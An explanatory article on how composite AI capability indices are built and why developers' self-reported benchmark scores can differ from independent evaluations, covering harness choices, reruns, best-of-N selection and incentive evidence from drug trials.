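# Why developers' own scores on composite AI capability indices are unreliable, and what independent evaluators do differently

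## What is a composite capability index, and who can score one?

A composite capability index combines an AI system's results on several tests into one figure, much as an average grade does for a pupil. The tests, or the domains of ability they represent, are the components of the index. Most components are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark might contain a thousand exam questions or a few dozen jobs to carry out from a computer's command line. Testing companies, academics and AI developers all publish composite indices, and readers use them to compare systems without working through dozens of separate results. According to VentureBeat, developers and enterprise buyers closely watch the rankings published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

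Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The best models then get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 directly, because the older model fails almost all of the new tests and the newer one passes almost all of the old ones. An index that links many overlapping tests can still put both on one scale. Epoch AI lists this as one advantage of its own index, which can compare models that never took the same benchmark.

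A composite index can also cover more abilities than a single test. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that one test is too narrow to measure how often language models get facts right. A model that summarises a supplied document well may do badly when it has to answer from memory, and vice versa, so they average the scores from four tests.

### From test results to one number

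To produce an index score, somebody has to choose the components, run the system on them, grade the answers, convert the grades to a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each component counts (its weight), add up the weighted results and publish the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents each of these steps, which makes the company's Intelligence Index a good example.

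The current version, 5.0.1 of November 2026, has nine components, and Artificial Analysis sets the conditions for running each one. In FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real open-source programs, a model gets three attempts at each of 132 tasks, with at most 500 turns per attempt. Grading differs from test to test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line jobs, and a job counts as done only if it passes all of its automatic checks. For the 1,000 exam questions of HLE-Diamond, another language model compares each answer with the official one. AA-Briefcase, which simulates long business projects, gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, that rises when the model's work beats a rival's.

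A rating of 1,300 and a score of 72% cannot go into one average as they stand. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so that 1,300 becomes 0.40, or 40 on a scale of 100. An imaginary index with three components can borrow that rule and show the rest of the arithmetic:

| Component | Raw result | On a 0–100 scale | Weight | Points |
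|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 60 tasks, three runs | 33, 36 and 39 tasks solved | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Knowledge, 1,000 questions | 720 correct | 72 | 25% | 18 |
| Report writing | Elo rating of 1,300 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Index | | | | 58 |

If $x_i$ is the normalised result on component $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the index is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = 0.5 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 72 + 0.25 \times 40 = 58.$$

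The 58 is a score on this index's own scale, not the percentage of questions the system answered correctly. With different weights, the same answers would have produced a different total.

Some real indices are simpler than this. The FACTS Score of Cheng and colleagues is a simple average of four accuracy figures, so anyone with those figures can recompute it. Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model in first place, has accuracies of 69.0, 46.1, 76.4 and 83.8, which average 68.8.

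### Averages, ability domains and estimates

The Intelligence Index is a fixed-weight average, like the imaginary one above. The weights are set in advance (currently a quarter for each of four categories of test) and are the same for every model until the next version comes out. A score therefore applies only to the version that produced it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 64.9 when it launched in June 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests, and the same model scored 50 on version 4.3.

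*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from human abilities. It takes ten domains from a long-established theory of human intelligence and weights them equally to produce an "AGI score" for artificial general intelligence. A score of 100% represents the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%. The framework describes tasks but has no fixed list of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations they can find.

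The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model based on methods from educational testing. It estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from whatever results exist, so nobody chooses the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and an AI model doesn't need to have taken them all. Epoch AI compares the result to an IQ test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 set at 150, and no maximum, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other AI models' scores.

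### Models, harnesses and products

It is often unclear exactly what was tested. A language model by itself only takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. To do a job at a command line, it needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops the attempt at some limit. The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and how many steps it may take.

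Testers use different harnesses and limits, and the same tester changes them over time. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis used the Terminus 2 harness and allowed 250 rounds of planning and action. For version 4.0 it switched to mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 500 steps and no summarising of earlier work, so the full transcript stays available to the model. Developers have their own harnesses, which they also sell or give to customers as coding tools. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents lists the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "83.4 with Codex CLI", which is OpenAI's command-line coding tool. Agents' Last Exam, another test, compared pairs such as Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5. Naming both the harness and the model is probably the more honest way to label any result of this sort.

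The score also depends on how attempts are counted. A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers often repeat a test. In the worked example, the three coding runs scored 55%, 60% and 65%. Their average, 60%, is the pass@1 score, the share of tasks the system solves on a single attempt. The repeats only make that estimate steadier. Best-of-N means reporting the highest score from N runs or settings instead. Using the best of the three runs, 65%, raises the whole index from 58 to 60.5.

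Pass@k looks similar but measures the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k attempts. If the system has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, pass@1 is 60% and pass@3 is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) contrasts pass@k with pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. In the same example, pass^3 is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. The two metrics are equal at one attempt, but by ten attempts pass@k is near 100% and pass^k is near zero. All of these measurements are legitimate if they are labeled correctly.

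The last distinction is between a model and a product built around one or more models. Claude Fable 5 is hard to classify. It shares its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic (2026) describes the two as configurations of a single model. But Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers that screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback.

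"The score of Claude Fable 5" can mean several things. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World lists 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 84.3 for Fable 5, which share the same weights. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's documentation, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts on that test ran into a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. The gap is much wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two results for it: 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in, and 55.56% with every refusal marked as a failure. A third score, measured without the classifiers, would better show what the underlying model can do, but the two published scores are more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers in its index and now mentions the fallback in the entry's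 name, as in "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)".

### Who does which step

A self-reported score is one that the system's developer publishes, whoever designed the test. Saying that developers "grade their own homework" lumps together jobs that different parties may do, so for any composite it helps to ask who designed the index, ran the system, graded the answers, set the weights and published the result. The answers vary widely across four indices. One is the Anthropic ECI, a modified copy of Epoch's index that Anthropic maintains and uses to track its own models.

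| Index | Design | Running | Grading | Weights | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, mostly from outsiders' tests | Artificial Analysis | Automatic checks and judge models | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, mostly from outsiders' tests | Epoch AI, outside leaderboards, some developers | Whoever ran the test | Epoch AI's statistical model | Epoch AI |
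| Anthropic ECI | Epoch AI (method), Anthropic (choice of tests) | Anthropic, for its own models | Anthropic, for its own models | Anthropic's refit of Epoch AI's model | Anthropic |
| FACTS Score | Google | Kaggle, which Google owns | Automated judge models | Google | Google |

A developer can run an outsider's index on its own system. In the strictest case, it would use the outsider's tasks and weights unchanged, but run the tasks, grade the answers and publish the score itself. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework allows this, since they write that anyone can assess the tasks by hand. The Anthropic ECI is a looser case because it applies an outside method to largely internal benchmark results. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic gives the model 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00.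 The number looks like an ECI score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on both scales, but Anthropic states that its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's public leaderboard. The names are easy to confuse, and Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of an earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, one day after publication to distinguish the two indices.

A developer can also assemble results from elsewhere, putting other people's published figures beside its own and running only part of the comparison or none of it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's coding results. As Digital Applied notes, it averaged its own models over five trials and copied competitors' figures from the competitors' own cards without re-running them. An average over such a table would be a composite of scores from several companies, each with its own harness. Outsiders such as Epoch AI also assemble results. Epoch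 AI supplements its own runs with outside leaderboards and, for a set of older benchmarks, with scores that developers reported.

In the remaining arrangement, a developer builds an index and then scores itself on it. Google researchers designed the FACTS suite and chose to weight its four parts equally. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science competitions and is listed among the paper's affiliations, runs the evaluations. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the results for 15 models, its own Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 68.8, another Gemini model second with 62.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 third with 61.8. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) present a Google DeepMind framework for measuring general intelligence and invite outsiders to build the tests in a Kaggle competition, so the developer and the public share the design work.

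Small companies also do this, with less documentation. *AI Just Scored 37.8% of Human Intelligence*, a post by Epic Programmer on the programmers' site DEV Community, introduces the AGCI Benchmark, which tests how well an AI system learns and remembers over time. The company behind the post built the benchmark and also makes Dropstone, an editor for writing software. In the first public run, the company's own product, Dropstone, took the lead with a score of 37.8% "of human intelligence".

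## Do developers' scores hold up when someone else runs the same test?

Developers' scores mostly hold up on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared its own score with the developer's published one. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | z |
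|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

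The standard error is a measure of how far Epoch AI's score is likely to be off by chance. Epoch AI treated its own score as the true one and calculated how many standard errors away the published score lay:

$$z = \frac{\text{published score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or 0.55. A gap is conventionally considered significant only if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone produces gaps that large less than 5% of the time. No model's z was beyond 1 in either direction. The p-values (the probability of a gap at least this big if only chance were at work) ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence of one specific trick, in which a developer samples many answers to each question and submits the most common one.

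This is good evidence against large inflation, because a score ten points too high would have stood out for any of the eight models, but it is much weaker evidence against small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test can detect a difference between a published score and Epoch AI's only if it is at least about 4 to 6 points. Developers compete over smaller margins than that. For example, the published scores of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lie within 1.8 points of one another.

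Pooling the models helps, because some of the noise cancels out. Mistral has to come out first. The company never published a GPQA score for that model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers did publish, six are higher than Epoch AI's. The average gap is 8.0 / 7, or 1.1 points, and if the errors are independent its standard error is

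$$\frac{\sqrt{2.2^2 + 3.2^2 + 3.2^2 + 2.8^2 + 2.0^2 + 2.6^2 + 2.7^2}}{7} \approx 1.0.$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points, which is compatible with anything from no inflation to three points of it. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the seven would favour the developers one time in sixteen. Developers' scores may be slightly too high, but these data can't establish that. A one-point excess wouldn't have to be dishonest, since developers know which settings suit their own models.

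Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike, yet Epoch AI's standard errors probably include it. Comparing the answers question by question would remove that noise and give a more precise result, but it would require the developers' results on each question as well as their overall percentages.

### Why GPQA is an easy case

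GPQA Diamond is also about as simple to reproduce as a test gets. The model receives an instruction, a question and four possible answers. Still, Epoch AI found that four public programs for running the test worded the instruction differently and had default temperatures (a setting for how random the model's output is) from 0 to 1. It then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, those differences were not statistically significant.

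Tests in which a model has to carry out a job are much more sensitive to how they are run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Epoch calls the choice of harness the largest single influence on overall performance. Agreement on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that a developer's Terminal-Bench or FrontierCode score would be reproduced in a rerun, and tests like these two make up a growing part of the composite indices.

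### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, because an outside body, ARC Prize, ran the same model with two harnesses and published both sets of results. ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024. Its test puts a model into simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so it loses points for unnecessary actions before finishing a level. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

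The public set has 25 games that anyone can play. Official scores for leading models come from a "semi-private" set. ARC Prize doesn't publish this set but has to send it to the developers' servers during a test.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026), two OpenAI staff members say the low score puzzled them, since Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. They read some of Sol's attempts and blamed two features of the official harness.

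First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early discoveries about how the game worked.

OpenAI wrote its own version of the harness using two settings from its programming interface (API). "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning available from one turn to the next. "Compaction" summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model keeps the main points of text that would otherwise be lost. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On the public set, Sol scored 13.3% with the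 official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's harness, Sol also needed a sixth as many output tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the record at the time. The two scores come from different harnesses and almost certainly from different sets of games. There is no simple way to correct for the games. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder, so a model should score lower on them, but under the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially. OpenAI's experiment is a convincing before-and-after comparison on one set of games, but it doesn't show what Sol would have scored on the leaderboard.

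In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and this time ARC Prize ran both versions itself, on the semi-private games. The "standard harness" gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

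| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,100 to $17,300. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it.

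The figure that spread was 99.9%, which is the highest of the six adapter results. ARC Prize runs each configuration once and doesn't average, so the small differences within that column could easily be chance. Choosing the best of them is a mild case of best-of-N, worth 1.3 points over the result at maximum effort. (The draft of OpenAI's launch post had 98.6% and the live version 99.99%, according to Fortune (2026).)

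The bigger problem was that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which it scored with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. This made it look as if one generation of models had raised scores from near zero to near perfect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points separate the two models under the standard harness (7.8% and 62.7%), and the other 37.2 come from giving Astra the adapter. A second fair comparison would require an adapter result for Sol on the same games, but the only figure with similar settings is OpenAI's 38.3% on the public set.

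TNW's headline goes too far the other way, though. The same two features raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, while Astra always scored at least 96.7% with them. The games were different, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly 60 points. The adapter let Astra use an ability that the standard harness partly hid, and Sol had much less of that ability.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the people who build software around it. That software can change scores dramatically. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game environment with a hand-made harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If every company could use software like that, a leaderboard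 would rank engineering teams as much as models. Epoch AI similarly says that adapting the harness to each model in coding tests encourages developers to tune it until the score rises, and makes scores hard to compare directly.

OpenAI replies that a generic harness also involves choices, some of which severely limit a model's performance. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. A test that deletes the reasoning after each move measures a configuration that few customers would use. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with its own settings, which it says best match real use. OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

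The shared harness also may not have been equally fair to every company. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the seemingly neutral harness would have handicapped OpenAI more than Anthropic.

Later results show that an adapter can raise one model's score much more than another's. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's figures from December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, a gain of 29.7 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%, a gain of 47.7 points. Astra's lead over Argon therefore shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads both models with the standard harness, at 81.2%. A company could report whichever measure favors its model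 without altering any scores.

Chollet responded to OpenAI's July experiment by ruling out any harness that is custom-made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose API settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer can use them. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". OpenAI's two settings meet these conditions.

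After the Astra tests, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result on its leaderboard, with labels. This seems right, because someone comparing models under identical conditions needs the score from the standard harness, while someone planning to build a product on Astra needs the score from the adapter harness. Reporting both is harder in a composite index, which usually has room for only one. If ARC-AGI-3 counted for a quarter of an index, switching from Astra's 62.7% to its 99.9% would raise the total by 9.3 points, with no change to the model.

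### The earlier gap over o3

OpenAI's o3 prompted a similar dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other leading models scored below 2%. FrontierMath is a collection of original, very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 available to customers and got about 10%.

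OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound that matched what Epoch AI later measured, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He didn't know what the higher scores meant, and he was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. For o3-mini, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* puts OpenAI's figure at 32%, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

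Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the differences. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have let the model compute for longer, or the scores may differ because OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The problem set alone probably can't explain the difference for o3. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290, a model that repeated those answers and failed every added problem would still score 45 / 290, or 15.5%.

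A fourth reason is that the model had changed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that the December scores came from a prerelease version. ARC Prize had also tested that version on its earlier puzzles, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse. So the 25% may have been a true measurement, but for customers it was little more useful than a false one, because they couldn't buy the system tested and outsiders couldn't repeat the test conditions.

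The test itself also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the errors may not have changed any grades, but both the 25% and the 10% scores came from the uncorrected version.

### When the outside score is too low

A lower score from an independent tester does not necessarily mean that the developer exaggerated, because outside testers make mistakes too, and many of their mistakes push scores down. Getting a model to show its best performance on a test, called elicitation, takes effort. A developer has months to find good settings for its own model, while an outside tester may have days, with dozens of other models waiting. If the tester uses poor settings, it will under-elicit the model and publish a score below what the model can do.

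Some of this comes from the interface that connects the tester to the model. Many testers use a common type that works with almost every company's models but may not support all of a model's features. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service. OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Both companies have an interest in reporting large differences because they want testers to use their software, but the ARC-AGI-3 results make a large effect of this kind easy to believe.

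Open models are also hard to test consistently because many companies host them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through a range of hosts and got different scores depending on the host. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty answers or cut long ones short. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. The reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels there. Hosts also served a new model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish soon after a release, when hosting has the most bugs.

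Epoch AI hasn't always been able to keep connection failures from affecting its scores. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which then had 48 private problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, but Epoch AI had marked three problems wrong only because the connection kept failing. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%. Grok 4 scored 2% on the same tier with connection errors on eight problems, so it could have scored at most 19% without them. Those are upper limits, and a model that failed most of the other problems would probably have failed most of these too. Readers can calculate these limits only because Epoch AI published the error counts next to the scores.

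Limits on computation can have the same effect. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit per FrontierMath problem tenfold after noticing that more and more models were running out of tokens. It reran some recent, strong models under the new limit. Earlier scores may understate what the models could do with more tokens, although the old limit was the same for all of them.

Developers can make under-elicitation less likely by helping outside testers with setup. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. But such a guide also brings the developer's preferred settings into the independent result. A tester can address this by publishing the settings or, as ARC Prize did, by also running the test with its own.

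Readers can't interpret a gap between two scores from its size alone. They also need to know what the developer did differently and whether anyone else can do it. Astra's 37-point gap came mostly from memory settings that any customer can switch on. The gap for o3 probably involved differences in computation, harness and model version, and customers couldn't reach the higher score.

### Reruns are uncommon in release reports

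The same issue arises when a developer copies rivals' scores from their announcements into its comparison table instead of running the rivals' models itself.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, counted how often this happens. He drew 40 technical reports at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download. The reports date from 2020 to 2026. Only 8 of the 40 reran all their comparison models under one setup. Another 20 are labelled "mixed" in his data, which suggests that they reran only some of those models. In 22 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports.

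Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. According to the study's table, only one of them, the report on the small French model Mistral 7B, was also among the eight whose developers reran tests on rival models.

Language models coded the reports in this study. Two read each report independently, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every quotation they relied on existed. No person has checked the results yet, so the exact counts could shift. A large shift is unlikely, because the two models agreed on 82% to 93% of reports for the three questions here. The sample excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, and also open models with no linked paper, which Türkoğlu describes as the least documented. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the biggest companies rerun tests on their rivals' models, though Anthropic copied competitors' figures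 for at least some of its Fable 5 comparisons.

Copying a score can be reasonable, such as when a developer has no access to the rival model. The harm depends on the test. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that a copied GPQA score will usually be within a few points of what a rerun would give, but a copied ARC-AGI-3 score could be off by more than 30 points if the table doesn't name the harness. Türkoğlu proposes that developers rerun the comparison models under one setup for their release reports and mark any copied scores. Marking them takes almost no effort, since the developer already knows where it got each number.

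## How do incentives and choice push a self-reported score up?

By the time a developer announces a model, it usually has several true results for the same benchmark, from different runs, settings and versions of the model. It chooses which one to publish and has a financial incentive to choose a higher one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, writes that topping the leaderboards can help AI companies win customers and hire engineers and researchers. Investors matter too, since OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. If staff rerun a test when the result disappoints them and stop when it pleases them, the published scores will be too high, even though each one is real and nobody has lied.

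### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies have a similar incentive, and researchers have measured its effect on results. Several trials with different funders often compare the same two drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, could hold the drugs constant and compare results by funder. She used double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which drug. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

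Three trials are too few to prove much, but the pattern held across her data. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker or marketer sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship. The sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dosage and patients. Most of the gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding the unpublished trials shrank it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

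*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, and the sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding.

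We can't use these numbers to decide how much to discount AI scores. Outsiders can rerun many benchmarks within days, which limits how much a developer can inflate a score, and developers' GPQA scores were at most slightly too high. But discarding a result also costs much less in AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, while ARC Prize's most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $50,000. The drug evidence also suggests that checking how a developer ran a test isn't enough, because the bias may come from tests it ran and never published.

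### What a developer can choose

A developer chooses which tests to show, which rivals to compare its model with, how much reasoning effort to allow, which run to report and which version of the model to enter. Outsiders can observe the choice of tests most easily. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 large developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models released in 2025.

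The release announcements studied included results on 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, based on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they scored their own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

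Developers also labelled the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others filed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A developer building a composite index can therefore count the same result toward whichever ability's score needs raising.

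The study covers only the results developers announced, so it can't show that they hid bad ones. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where a developer may report less flattering numbers. Some of the variety in tests is probably innocent, since a model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code, and developers drop old tests once every model passes them.

Emphasizing some scores can have much the same effect as omitting others. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and leads with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A table much further down shows Astra with 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind three Claude models, the best of which has 65.7. The table has no column for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which TNW reports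 was also ahead of Astra on that index. OpenAI did publish the composite on which it trailed, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would not have learned that Astra was behind.

OpenAI also notes that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Since the best reasoning setting can differ from test to test, the scores together may not reflect any single setting a customer could select. Developers also choose how to word the instructions. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to follow the project's conventions, avoid needless test files and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles one it uses in its Codex product and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Even with this message, Astra scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5 on the extended version, at 64.5% to 64.9%.

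### How much the best of several runs adds

The effect of choosing the best run is easier to calculate. Suppose a developer runs a test $N$ times with identical settings. Each score is the system's true average, $\mu$, plus some luck, and the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the $N$ scores then averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma.$$

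Here $c_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, because a single run is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, and rises to 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the best of five runs is too high by about 2.3 points on average (1.16 × 2).

Two points of noise is a reasonable assumption for tests in which a model carries out a job, though the amount varies a lot. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models through SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times for each combination. Within each combination, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness,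 didn't help.

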